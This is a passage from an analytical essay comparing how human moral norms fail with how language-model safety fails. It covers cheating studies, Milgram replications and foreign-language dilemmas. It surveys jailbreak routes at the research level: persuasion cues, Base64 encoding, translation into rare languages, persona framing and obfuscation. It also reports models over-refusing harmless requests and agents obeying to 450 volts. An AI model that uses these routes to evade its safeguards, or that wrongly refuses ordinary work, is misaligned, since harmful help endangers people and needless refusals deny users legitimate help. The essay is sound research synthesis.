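The 2026 evidence is mixed. Meincke and colleagues found that persuasion still worked on three models with reasoning enabled, and infer that the susceptibility lies below explicit reasoning. Yet the same models resisted strongly when their reasoning identified the tactic, which is roughly what Millière would expect from deliberation that detects a conflict. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) supports his diagnosis for some families of model. It describes a broad moral understanding that forms in pretraining, and a refusal mechanism, added later, that responds to a narrow signal of harm and makes little use of the rest. The gpt-oss models are an exception, because their deliberation can change whether they refuse. The change can go in either direction, so a good argument for complying may work as well as one for refusing.

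Millière's statement that a determined attacker can fairly easily get harmful output from any current model is out of date, given FAR.AI's results from July 2026. Those results don't refute his account of training, because separate monitors may have blocked some of the attacks. In an earlier version of his abstract, he denied that models have any mechanism for rationally resolving conflicts between norms, but in the published abstract of *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) he says only that they lack a "robust capacity" to do so. The weaker claim fits the newer reasoning models better.

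### A shared cause or an imitation?

A model may yield to an expert's name because deference wins a conflict between its objectives, as it might in a person. Or it may have learned from human text that people who hear such a name tend to comply, and continue the conversation accordingly. Meincke and colleagues favour an explanation closer to imitation. Pretraining text contains many examples of people deferring to authority and returning favours, and human raters then reinforce the pattern by rewarding polite and cooperative answers. The researchers call the resulting behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it resembles ours without requiring our experience or understanding.

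Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan they had found that a model is more likely to do something if it is shown that a survey of people recommended it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. If the model were conforming to its own group, one might expect other AIs to matter at least as much as people. The finding fits imitation better, because human writing describes many people who follow other people and few who follow a poll of chatbots. Alternatively, the model may treat human opinion as better evidence of what is acceptable, which would involve neither conformity nor imitation.

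A further problem with copies of Milgram's experiment is that a model may reproduce published results from its training data, because the original is one of the most widely described studies in psychology. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) used a language model to play Milgram's participants, and the simulated teachers stopped most often at 300 volts, where the real ones had begun to refuse. The model could have learned that detail from textbooks, so the experiment also included a new obedience scenario that training data could not have contained.

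Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it* reports on a more recent University of Haifa replication of Milgram's experiment, in which agents built on two versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Kimi went to 450 volts in 79% of 80 runs. Afterwards the models rated the stronger shocks as less moral than the weaker ones. Ziv Ben-Zion, one of the researchers, takes this to mean that they understood and obeyed anyway. But when a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human. It was then playing one of Milgram's participants, and an accurate portrayal would usually end at 450 volts. A model that recognized the experiment might also have known that nobody gets hurt, as some of Milgram's participants may have guessed.

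Recall alone can't explain the results, though. If the 11 open-weight models had all been repeating the famous result, their rates should have clustered near 65%, but they ranged from 0% to 96%. Differences in training evidently matter, even if the tendency to continue comes from human text.

Imitation and competing objectives can both explain why a model gives way, because fitting human text is one of the goals that training rewards. But if the model is imitating people, that would weaken any inference from their motives to its own. The psychology of persuasion could still predict which cues are worth testing on a model, since those cues are common in human writing. A participant's dread of making a scene, however, would explain a model's compliance only indirectly, through training text written by people who felt that dread and described what they did.

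## Do people's norms fail to reach unfamiliar situations?

GPT-4 answered some harmful requests written in Base64, which its safety training had probably never covered. The human counterpart would be someone who understands a situation well but doesn't apply a norm to it because they learned the norm in other kinds of situations. In the 1920s, the American psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May came close to concluding that children's honesty normally works this way. In their view, a child learns to be honest in one kind of situation at a time.

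### Eleven thousand children

Their project, the Character Education Inquiry, was based at Teachers College, Columbia University, and published its first volume, *Studies in Deceit*, in 1928. According to Fairchild's (2006) dissertation on the project's influence on American schools, 10,865 pupils took the tests of deceit and spent an average of four hours on them.

In one classroom test, pupils answered vocabulary questions and handed in their papers. In a later lesson they got the papers back with an answer key and marked their own work. The researchers had copied every paper, so they could see which answers a pupil had changed. In another test, pupils had to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut. In one version with wooden blocks, the chance of succeeding three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096. Pupils could also cheat by adding answers to a speed test when they were supposed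 to be correcting it, exaggerating their results in an athletic contest, or getting forbidden help with work at home. To test for stealing, an examiner handed out numbered boxes of puzzles. Each box held a dime that seemed to belong to a puzzle nobody had been asked to do, and the examiner later checked which boxes came back without it.

A child who cheated in one way was only slightly more likely than other children to cheat in another. The correlations between different kinds of deceit averaged roughly 0.2, so behaviour on one kind of test accounted for about 4% (0.2²) of the variation on another. Tests of the same kind correlated much more strongly. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not a unified trait and depends on the situation. May had told a conference in Chicago earlier that year that habits carry over only to situations with "elements in common", which is close to a definition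 of mismatched generalization.

But the correlations don't establish that the norm failed to reach some of the tests. A poor speller who runs fast has a reason to cheat at vocabulary but not at athletics. Even if every child had recognized what counted as cheating on every test, the correlations could have been just as low because the children wanted different things.

### How consistent is dishonesty?

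Later researchers disputed the claim that honesty is specific to situations. In *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (1963), the psychologist Roger Burton left out the least reliable tests and found a single underlying dimension in the rest that accounted for roughly 35% to 43% of the variation. He concluded that children bring some general tendency toward honesty to each new temptation, though he agreed that nobody is simply honest or dishonest.

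That sounds like a refutation, but both sides were describing much the same numbers. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, their main common dimension accounts for a share of the variation equal to

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

Six tests with correlations of 0.28 would therefore give 40%. The same correlations look small when used to predict one act from another but fairly large when used to summarize many. For example, if every test correlated at 0.2 with every other, the totals of two sets of ten tests would correlate at about 0.71.

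Recent work also finds moderate consistency. In *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field* (2018), Zhixin Dai, Fabio Galeotti and Marie Claire Villeval recruited public transport passengers in Lyon and found that fare dodgers cheated more than paying passengers in a game played for money. In *Who Lies?* (2018), Daniel Heck and colleagues pooled data from about 5,000 people in several cheating experiments and found that those who scored high on honesty-humility, a personality trait measured by questionnaire, cheated less. But the same person could still act quite differently depending on the task and setting.

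Julius Maller, who worked on the Inquiry, found that tests of honesty, cooperation, inhibition and persistence all correlated positively. He thought they all reflected a readiness to give up an immediate gain for a larger one later. If he was right, the general tendency that carries over from one situation to the next is largely self-control rather than an ability to recognize cheating, and children who lack self-control override their norms more often.

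The philosopher John Doris defends a version of the older conclusion in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998). He argues that people mostly have "local" traits, meaning that they behave consistently in very similar situations but differently in others that fall under the same virtue. One of his examples is a 1972 experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, in which a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a telephone booth. Fourteen of the 16 people who had just found a dime in the coin return helped her, compared with one of the 25 who had found nothing. Later studies didn't reliably replicate the effect, so the example is weaker than it first appears. The result is also hard to explain as a failure of recognition, because papers on the ground look the same whether or not someone has found a dime.

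Doris points out that such experiments can be read as being about what people do or about what they perceive. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway and found that students in a hurry were less likely to help. Time pressure may have outweighed the wish to help someone they saw was in need, or it may have kept them from seeing the need. Darley and Batson thought that both had happened, in different students. Some didn't seem to have taken the scene as calling for a decision, while others arrived looking anxious, as though they had decided not to stop.

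Even the students who didn't notice are a poor example of mismatched generalization. The norm they had learned covered the man, and with more time they would presumably have applied it to him. Hurrying narrowed their attention for a few minutes but didn't change what the norm covered.

### Did the children know it was cheating?

The Inquiry provides unusually good evidence on this because its researchers tested children's beliefs about right and wrong as well as their conduct. Hartshorne and May (1927) compared the two in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*. In one test, children judged whether characters in short stories had done right, wrong, or something wrong but excusable. In one story, Helen cheats on a test because nearly everyone else in the class is cheating. In another, John cheats to help his class win a contest for high grades. The table shows how 358 children judged the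 two stories and what share of each group had cheated at least once when they had the chance.

| Verdict | Helen: children | Of these, had cheated | John: children | Of these, had cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 50% | 14 | 93% |
| Excusable | 26 | 69% | 45 | 67% |
| Wrong | 322 | 73% | 299 | 72% |

Nine in ten children said Helen was wrong, but 235 of those 322 had themselves cheated. They were no more honest than the children who excused her. The only sign of a link between the children's judgments and their behavior is that 13 of the 14 who approved of John's cheating had cheated, though that group is small.

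Another test, called Recognitions, came close to measuring the scope of a norm. It listed acts and asked children to mark each as cheating, lying, stealing, wrong in some other way, or not wrong at all. Some were clear cases and others were borderline, such as using expired streetcar transfers or riding on the back of a truck without the driver's knowledge. If children cheated mainly because they didn't recognize an act as cheating, those who scored well on this test should have cheated less. Among 458 children, the correlation between their scores and how much they cheated on the speed tests was +0.03.

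This is fairly strong evidence against a gap in recognition, with some reservations. The children took a version of the test less than half as long as the original, which makes the measurement less precise. Other tests of moral knowledge better predicted who would copy from an answer key. Scores on one of them had a correlation of −0.40 with cheating, so children who knew more tended to cheat less. Hartshorne and May call the overall relation in individuals nearly negligible, which seems too strong given that result, although intelligence may explain part of the correlation.

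Moral knowledge was more closely related to honesty across whole classes than across individual children. One test of moral knowledge asked children what they would do or say in situations such as seeing a classmate cheat. Its correlation with copying from an answer key was −0.18 across 457 children, but −0.80 across the averages of their 16 classes, and −0.73 after allowing for intelligence. Hartshorne and May inferred that something in the class, the teacher or the school was raising both moral knowledge and honest conduct without connecting them in the child's own mind. For example, a class in which few others cheat may discourage copying just by making it more embarrassing, without teaching anyone that it is wrong.

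The methods also made ignorance unlikely in some of the tests. Fairchild reports that one of the Inquiry's requirements for a test of stealing was that the child must feel he is "actually stealing it from a particular person or institution," so a child who took the dime was meant to know that he was stealing. The researchers measured lying partly by asking pupils whether they had cheated on the earlier tests, and a pupil who falsely denied cheating probably understood what was wrong with it.

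In an earlier experiment by May at a Manhattan school, 3% of 245 children cheated while teachers watched closely. Time's *Cheater Children* reports that when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, "the cheaters seized their chance" and passed notes. Their waiting suggests that they saw something wrong with passing notes, but they may have cared only about getting caught. In that case, they never held the norm, and their cheating was not a norm failure.

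People's norms could still have gaps in particular cases. Helen's story uses the word "cheated", but a pupil with an answer key has to recognize without being told that using it is cheating. Hartshorne and May warned that what people do may be better evidence of what they know about right and wrong than what they say. But their data give little reason to think that most of the children who cheated didn't realize it.

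### Cheating for tokens

Adults who know that stealing money is wrong might fail to apply the norm to something that only stands for money. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely tested this in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008). Students had five minutes to work through 20 grids of numbers, looking for the two numbers in each grid that added up to exactly 10. They earned 50 cents for each grid they solved. An experimenter checked one group's answers. A second group disposed of their worksheets and reported their own scores. A third group also reported their own scores but received a token for each grid, which they exchanged for cash a few steps away.

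The students whose work was checked solved 3.5 grids on average. Those who reported their own scores claimed 6.2 if they were paid in cash and 9.4 if they were paid in tokens. If the groups were equally good at the task, paying in tokens instead of cash raised the average exaggeration from 2.7 grids to 5.9.

This is close to the test of keeping the pressure the same and restating the case plainly. Both groups could gain the same amount, and neither had to show any work. There was much less cheating when the reward was cash instead of tokens, as we would expect if the norm against stealing only partly covered taking tokens.

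But students who claimed tokens for grids they hadn't solved knew they were lying about their scores and knew what the tokens were worth. The norm against lying applied equally in both groups. Mazar and her colleagues explained the cheating with the theory that people cheat as far as they can while still thinking well of themselves, which Zickfeld and colleagues later relied on when they tested honesty oaths. Mazar's team didn't argue that the students had failed to notice what they were doing. Claiming a token is easier to describe as something milder than taking money. On this account, the students wanted the money and the token gave them an excuse, so another goal overrode the norm after they had at least half recognized that it applied.

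The procedure allows another explanation. The person who heard a student's false report handed over only a token, and someone else paid out the cash. This may have made the lie less awkward without changing how the student classified it. Researchers could test this by paying cash in two steps, with the first experimenter giving out a signed slip marked "$3.00".

Until independent laboratories repeat the token experiment, a difference as large as 3.2 grids is better treated as a promising hint than as an established effect. In another experiment from the same paper, students who tried to recall the Ten Commandments before the task didn't cheat. A coordinated replication in many laboratories, led by Bruno Verschuere and published in 2018, found that recalling the commandments didn't reduce cheating. It didn't repeat the token experiment, so it is only indirect evidence about the tokens, through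 the shared task and theory. In 2021, the researchers behind the blog *Data Colada* showed that car mileage data in a 2012 paper by Ariely, Mazar and others were fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper. Ariely, who had obtained the data from an insurance company, has denied fabricating them. Nobody has shown a similar problem in the token data.

### Copying what one would not take

Many people who would never steal a DVD from a shop have downloaded a film without paying. In *Why Do People Pirate?* (2016), Robert Eres, Winnifred Louis and Pascal Molenberghs found that people said they would be more willing to take digital goods without paying than physical ones. In brain scans, the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that earlier studies had linked to moral feeling, was more active when people imagined stealing physical goods than digital ones. People also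 seemed to find intangible objects harder to picture.

This may come from a norm that people learned with physical objects and apply only weakly to files. The scans can't confirm that, because the same region is active in many other tasks, and greater activity might reflect a more vivid image or a stronger expectation of punishment. Participants also only imagined stealing, which is not the same as doing it. In ordinary life, copying a file is easier than shoplifting and much less likely to lead to arrest, so a person whose norm was equally strong in both cases would probably still copy files more often.

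Someone who objects less to copying a song than to stealing a bicycle may not be making a mistake. The song's owner still has the song, and a person can think this through and conclude that copying is a lesser wrong, or not wrong at all. In *Digital Goods Are Valued Less Than Physical Goods*, Özgün Atasoy and Carey Morewedge (2018) found that people will pay less for a digital version of the same thing, and traced this to a weaker sense of owning it. People's lesser concern about taking digital copies may come from a belief that the copies are worth less and belong less firmly to anyone.

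Surveys suggest that downloaders usually knew the rule. In 2003, the Pew Internet Project asked Americans who downloaded music whether they cared if it was under copyright, and about two-thirds said they didn't, which implies that they had heard of the rule. Some may never have accepted that it had moral force, in which case they had no norm that could fail. Those who did accept it and downloaded anyway seem more like Mazar's students, in that they were tempted and had a way of describing the act that made it feel unlike stealing.

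### What sets off the aversion to harm

People learn the norm against violence early and with strong feelings attached, but those feelings can depend more on what an act looks like than on what it does. The norm may therefore not generalize better than a rule about property.

Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating Murder*, asked people to carry out pretend violence. They used a hammer to hit what looked like an experimenter's leg but was a pipe inside his trousers, fired a disabled gun at him, and smashed a lifelike baby doll against a table. Everyone knew the acts were harmless. Other participants watched someone else do the same, or performed similar movements that didn't resemble violence, such as hammering a nail. The researchers measured how much participants' blood vessels constricted, which tends to happen when people feel threatened. The vessels constricted most in the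 people who performed the pretend violence themselves.

The watchers saw the same imaginary injuries, so sympathy for a victim can't easily explain the difference. Physical effort can't either, since hammering a nail takes about as much. Cushman and colleagues concluded that people have an aversion to the act itself, triggered by its familiar features. Unease at doing something so odd to a stranger might account for part of the reaction, but that doesn't seem to be a sign of a false belief, since the participants went through with the acts and knew no one would get hurt.

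Features of the act also affect what people consider acceptable in hypothetical scenarios where someone is really harmed. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) used versions of the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sends one man off a footbridge into its path. They varied whether the agent touched the man, how close the two stood, and whether the agent used "personal force", meaning force from the agent's own muscles that acts directly on the victim.

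| How the man falls | Touch | Personal force | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Agent pushes him with a pole | No | Yes | 33% |
| Agent opens a trapdoor with a nearby switch | No | No | 59% |
| Agent opens the trapdoor from a distance | No | No | 63% |

Touch and distance made little difference, but removing personal force nearly doubled approval. The force mattered only when the agent used the man's body to stop the trolley. In another version, the agent had to run into a man, knocking him to his death, to reach the switch that would save the others. The agent foresaw the death but didn't need it to stop the trolley, and most people approved despite the force. Bence Bago and colleagues repeated the experiments in 45 countries in 2022 and found the effect of personal force in every group of cultures they compared, though the evidence for its link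 with intention was weaker outside Western countries. Some researchers have found that approval also changes with the language of the dilemma.

Together, the two experiments suggest that people can feel an aversion to harmless acts and too little aversion to harmful ones. If experience has tied the aversion to swinging an arm at a body or shoving someone, people will feel it when they use a rubber knife on someone, because the motion is similar, and feel it less when they flip a switch that kills. Many modern ways of hurting people look even less like violence. A person who could never strike a child may read a text message while driving past a school and feel nothing until something goes wrong.

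But the people who approved of opening the trapdoor had just read that the man would die, so they had recognized the harm. About 40% of those who judged the trapdoor versions disapproved. Greene and colleagues measured judgements, so nobody in their experiment broke a norm, and philosophers disagree about which judgement is mistaken. If saving five lives justifies killing one, the aversion to pushing is a false alarm, much like flinching at the disabled gun. If it doesn't, people's aversion to using the switch is too weak.

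These results suggest that a person's norm against harm has at least two parts: a belief about which acts are harmful, which covers almost any case described to them, and an aversion to harm, which applies to fewer cases. When a kind of harm is unfamiliar, people may still believe it is harmful but feel little aversion to it, so they know the norm applies but find it easier to set aside. To an observer, this would look like competing objectives, even though part of the cause is a failure to generalize. It would also help explain why fewer of Milgram's participants obeyed when they had to force the learner's hand onto the shock plate than when they only pressed a switch in another room, although seeing him may also have contributed.

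### Models that refuse harmless requests

Language models make the same two kinds of error. In *XSTest* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote harmless questions containing words that usually appear in harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program that has stopped responding. Meta's Llama 2, with the instructions Meta originally supplied, refused more than a third of them outright. Claude v1.3 had made a similar error in 2023 when it refused a harmless question inside a role play. Models that refused harmless requests like these could still answer a harmful request written in code.

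Wrongly refusing a harmless request resembles the reaction to pretend violence in more than behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's internal representations of harmless requests it wrongly refused still resembled those of other harmless requests until just before the reply. The model therefore seems to have had the information that the request was harmless when it refused, much as the participants knew that the gun was disabled when their blood vessels constricted. In both cases, surface features can trigger a response that conflicts with a better-informed assessment.

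In people, aversion is usually only one influence on the act, and Cushman's participants pulled the trigger despite feeling it. A model's refusal is itself the act, and a model that starts refusing will normally finish. A model's false alarms are therefore easy to count, while a person's may be detectable only as a change in their blood vessels.

The comparison also shows that only some jailbreaks have a plausible human parallel. Chua and colleagues found that persona framing suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal active, roughly as one would expect in a person who knows that a switch will kill someone but feels little reluctance to press it. Code obfuscation suppressed both signals. The human equivalent would be someone who can follow a request in every detail without realizing, while carrying it out, that it will hurt anybody. The cheating children, the students with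 tokens and the people who copy films don't fit that description.

### If they agree when asked

Nearly all the people in these studies would probably say that the norm applied, or at least know that others thought so. The studies are therefore cases of competing objectives by the most direct of the tests. Most of the 358 children had no difficulty with Helen, and almost everyone knows that claiming a token for an unsolved puzzle is dishonest.

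Answers to a direct question about honesty can be given too much weight, because the question itself can suggest the connection. A better method is to describe the situation to a second group, ask what they notice about it, and count how many mention honesty unprompted. If people mention it at once when the payment is in cash but seldom when it is in tokens, the tokens have affected whether people recognize that the norm applies. If they mention it equally often in both cases, the tokens must have made the norm easier to override. Some people also deliberately avoid noticing, which neither result would reveal.

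It would also help to vary what students could gain. Mazar and her colleagues varied the form of the payment but not whether students had anything to gain. Suppose some students could report a false score for worthless tokens. If the tokens had taken the act outside the norm, careless or inflated reports should appear even then. If the tokens made a difference only when there was a reward, students were using them as an excuse. Mismatched generalization in a model doesn't seem to need much temptation beyond the request itself, although following requests is already one of the goals that its training rewards.

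The clearest evidence that people can fail to recognize a norm without prompting comes from professional training. In the 1980s, James Rest, Muriel Bebeau and Catherine Yamoor developed a test in which dental students listened to recorded conversations between a dentist and a patient, then responded as the dentist. Nobody told them what the problem was. A case might involve a patient whose previous dentist had done poor work, which raises the question of what to tell the patient. Graders scored whether students noticed the ethical issue. Scores varied widely, even among students who reasoned well about dilemmas that someone else had pointed out. Teaching with such cases improved scores, as we would expect if the students' earlier examples had not covered these situations.

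The dental students had no obvious reason to ignore the issue, since they had no money to gain and no one was pressuring them. That makes them better candidates for mismatched generalization than the children or the students paid in tokens. But they were new to dentistry, and some may have missed the ethical problem because they didn't yet know what poor dental work looks like or how a dentist normally talks to a patient. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain GPT-4's failure with Base64, which it could read well enough to answer the question.

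## Does a change of language or wording weaken norms in people as it does in models?

Translating a request changes its form but keeps its content nearly the same. If a person or a model understands both versions but follows a norm in only one, the norm seems to depend on the form. Researchers have given chatbots harmful requests in many languages, and given people moral dilemmas in languages they learned at school. These studies are about as close as existing research comes to giving people and models the same test.

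### Languages with little training data

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 refused harmful requests much less reliably in languages that are rare online. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and labelled the responses by hand. GPT-4 answered fewer than 1% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. In each of the eight more common languages, it answered fewer than 15%. The paper's headline figure of 79% is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of four rare languages, and the rate for each language alone was lower.

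Yong and colleagues classified this as mismatched generalization. But GPT-4 handled some of the rare languages worse than others. In Hmong, 67% of its responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers, and often it just named the language or translated the request into English.

By 2026, the gap was small for the strongest models but still wide for small ones. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in English and ten African languages, using harmful and harmless requests based on realistic situations in African countries. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how well each response handled the risk and how good its language was. The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the ten models.

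| Model | Safety: African languages | Safety: English | Language quality: African languages | Language quality: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's safety score was only 2 points lower in the African languages than in English, while Llama's was 44 points lower. The judge model is from the same OpenAI family as Luna and may have scored it too high, but this bias is less likely to affect the difference between Luna's two scores.

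A small model asked in Yoruba to help with a crime may fail to help without refusing. Azime and colleagues found many responses too garbled to help anyone, which a simple count of harmful answers would record as safe. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports a similar problem in more common languages. Among 200 Chinese and Hindi answers from small models that a judge rated as not harmful, only 40% were real refusals. In about half, the model either objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer. For larger models, refusals made up 70% to 91% of non-harmful answers in every language.

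Small models also make the opposite error. According to *IndicSafe* (2026), one version of Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

Government AI institutes from several countries jointly tested two mid-sized open models and found smaller differences between languages. Safety in nine other languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

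### A weaker signal of harm

A model might fail to refuse a harmful request in a rare language because it doesn't recognize the harm, or because recognizing the harm is less likely to lead it to refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to determine which happens in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages that are common on the web. In six that are rare, they refused 43.9% of harmful requests and only 9.8% of harmless ones.

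The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the common languages and used it to score requests in the rare ones. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But harmful requests in the rare languages scored lower than those in the common ones. Suppose that harmful requests in English score about 8, harmless ones score about 2, and the model refuses anything above 6. If harmful requests in a rare language score about 5 and harmless ones about 1, the model still represents the two kinds differently but refuses very few of the harmful requests.

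Adding the direction to the model's activations restored many refusals. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each rare language to set a better threshold for when to add it. This widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

Information about harm thus seems to carry over to rare languages, though too weakly to produce reliable refusals. The paper's title goes further than this evidence, because a researcher may be able to read information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use. The measurements also come from the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations follow refusal more than harmfulness. A low score may therefore reflect a weaker tendency to refuse rather than weaker recognition of harm. In Qwen, the researchers' classifier had correctly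 flagged most of the harmful requests that the model still answered after the intervention, so a better threshold would not have helped with those.

### Moral dilemmas in a second language

People can also respond differently to the same dilemma in a foreign language. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave the footbridge dilemma to 725 students who were native speakers of Spanish or English and had learned the other as a foreign language. In their native language, 18% said they would push a man to his death to stop a trolley from killing five people. In the foreign language, 44% did. When the students could save the five by switching the trolley to a track where it would kill one person, about 80% chose to do so in either language.

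Guessing doesn't explain the whole rise from 18% to 44%, even if the students understood less in the foreign language. About 81% of them would have had to choose at random. That would have lowered support for using the switch from 81% to about 56%, but support hardly changed. The culture associated with a language doesn't explain the result either, because the effect appeared both in English for Spanish speakers and in Spanish for English speakers.

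Later research suggests a smaller effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples with 9,672 people and found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations in personal dilemmas such as the footbridge. If willingness to push the man follows a bell curve, an effect of that size would raise the share of people willing to push him from 18% to about 28%. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a meta-analysis that found an even smaller effect, and two preregistered studies with German participants found none.

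Even if the larger estimates are right, this effect differs from GPT-4's failure in Zulu. Everyone in Costa's experiment had read that the man would die, and choosing to sacrifice him in a hypothetical case might be the right judgement. The result shows that people can give less weight to a prohibition when a case is in another language, even when they understand the case well enough to see that the prohibition applies.

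### Less feeling or less access to the rule

Costa and colleagues suggest that a foreign language provokes weaker emotions, so people are less put off by the thought of pushing someone. There is physical evidence for the first part. In *Taboo words and reprimands elicit greater autonomic reactivity in a first language*, Harris and colleagues (2003) tested 32 Turkish speakers who had learned English later. As participants rated words and phrases for pleasantness, fingertip electrodes measured their skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. Taboo words and childhood reprimands such as "Shame on you!" produced stronger reactions in Turkish than in English. Pavlenko (2012) reviewed a wider range of studies and also concluded that people process emotion more automatically in their first language.

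Reprimands are especially relevant because parents use them to teach norms. But a weaker reaction to a reprimand doesn't show that a person is more likely to do what it forbids.

Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, tested whether weaker emotion explains the change in judgement. Chinese students who read the footbridge and switch dilemmas in English reported less distress about both, but only their judgement of the footbridge dilemma changed. The drop in distress did not statistically account for that change.

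Geipel and colleagues propose instead that a foreign language makes rules harder to recall. Children mostly learn rules as prohibitions of particular acts, in their native language, and memories are easier to recall in the language they were formed in. People know a rule against pushing someone off a bridge but none against flipping a switch, so a foreign language should change only the first judgement. The researchers also asked German speakers about keeping the cash from a rich person's lost wallet. On a scale where 1 meant forbidden and 4 permissible, the average rating was 1.90 in German and 2.42 in English.

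The two explanations fit different kinds of failure. If the norm comes to mind but evokes less emotion, another consideration can outweigh it more easily, which would be a case of competing objectives. If the norm doesn't come to mind because the person learned it in another language, that is about the closest research on people has come to finding mismatched generalization.

The evidence for the second explanation is thin, though. The wallet result comes from a study of 72 people, and even those who read the case in English on average rated keeping the money as less than permissible. If using a foreign language makes everyday rules harder to recall, it should clearly affect judgements of everyday wrongdoing, but Zhu and colleagues found no reliable effect (0.12 standard deviations).

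It is also unclear whether fluency reduces the effect. In Costa's experiment, the effect was larger among less proficient speakers, and *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) found the same across studies of the footbridge dilemma. But *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) found that proficiency made no difference.

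### Lying in a foreign language

In 2018, Yoella Bereby-Meyer and colleagues asked speakers of Hebrew, Korean, Spanish and English to roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting a higher number. On average, participants inflated their reports less in a foreign language than in their native one, the opposite of what we would expect if a foreign language simply weakened people's norms.

The researchers explain this by supposing that the impulse to lie for gain is quick and automatic, and that a foreign language slows people down, giving them time to resist. On this account, a foreign language weakens both the temptation and the norm, and people's behavior depends on which it weakens more.

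Suppose a person lies whenever temptation is stronger than the norm against lying. In their native language, temptation has a strength of, say, 7 and the norm 6, so they lie. If using a foreign language reduces temptation to 4 and the norm to 5, they tell the truth, even though the norm is weaker. We therefore can't infer from a change in behaviour alone whether a norm has weakened. The footbridge dilemma avoids some of this difficulty because the person choosing has nothing to gain.

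Later experiments on lying in a foreign language have given inconsistent results. One proposed reason people might lie more in a foreign language is that the lie seems to reveal less about them. That would make lying easier for people who want to think of themselves as honest, as in the theory that Zickfeld and colleagues used to explain cheating on taxes.

A rare language can weaken a model's ability to answer as well as its refusals. GPT-4 gave fewer harmful answers in Hmong than in Zulu, mainly because so many of its Hmong responses were useless. As models improve, they lose less of their ability in rare languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists test scores for Yoruba that range from 87.0% to 98.5% depending on the model, compared with 97.4% to 99.5% for German. If a model's refusals don't carry over to Yoruba as well as its ability does, it will become more dangerous in Yoruba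 as it becomes more capable.

But the comparison is limited, because the participants could report a false number in either language, and the language apparently changed their impulse to do so. A model that gives a garbled answer in Hmong may follow the instruction just as readily but be less able to write in that language.

### Milder words for the same act

People can also change how an act sounds by rewording it in the same language. Bandura called one form of this euphemistic labelling, as when a government describes killing civilians as collateral damage. He often cited a 1975 experiment by Edward Diener and colleagues, in which people treated another person more aggressively when the researchers presented the attack as a game than when they called it aggression. But calling something a game also suggests that the other person has agreed to it and that the rules permit it, so participants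 may have reasonably concluded that the norm against hurting people applied less strongly.

In a 2021 study that separated the effect of wording from that of the facts more carefully, Alexander Walker and colleagues asked about 1,900 Americans to judge acts described in either harsh or mild terms, such as "torture" or "enhanced interrogation". People judged the acts more favourably when the term was mild. When the researchers added a detailed description of the acts, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

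Some of a euphemism's effect therefore comes from what it leaves out. Readers who see only the mild term may imagine a milder act, and the description corrects that impression. The effect that remains when readers also see the description is closer to an override, because they know what happened and still judge it less harshly. However, these readers were judging other people, and someone deciding whether to commit the act may react differently.

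Replacing sensitive words in a request to a model looks similar. Röttger and colleagues showed that models have refused harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a computer program, just because they contained an alarming word. If such words help to trigger refusal, a harmful request without them should be more likely to get through. Chua and colleagues found little harmfulness signal in a target model as it read requests that another model had repeatedly reworded. Those rewordings changed much more than single words, so they don't show how much any one word contributes.

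The design that Walker's group used would also help here. A researcher could give a model a request in mild terms, with and without a full account of what the act involves. If the model refused only when given the account, the mild wording had probably hidden the harm. If it complied both times, the wording had more likely affected how it used information it already had. The account would have to avoid alarming words, or the model might refuse because of them.

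### The name of a game

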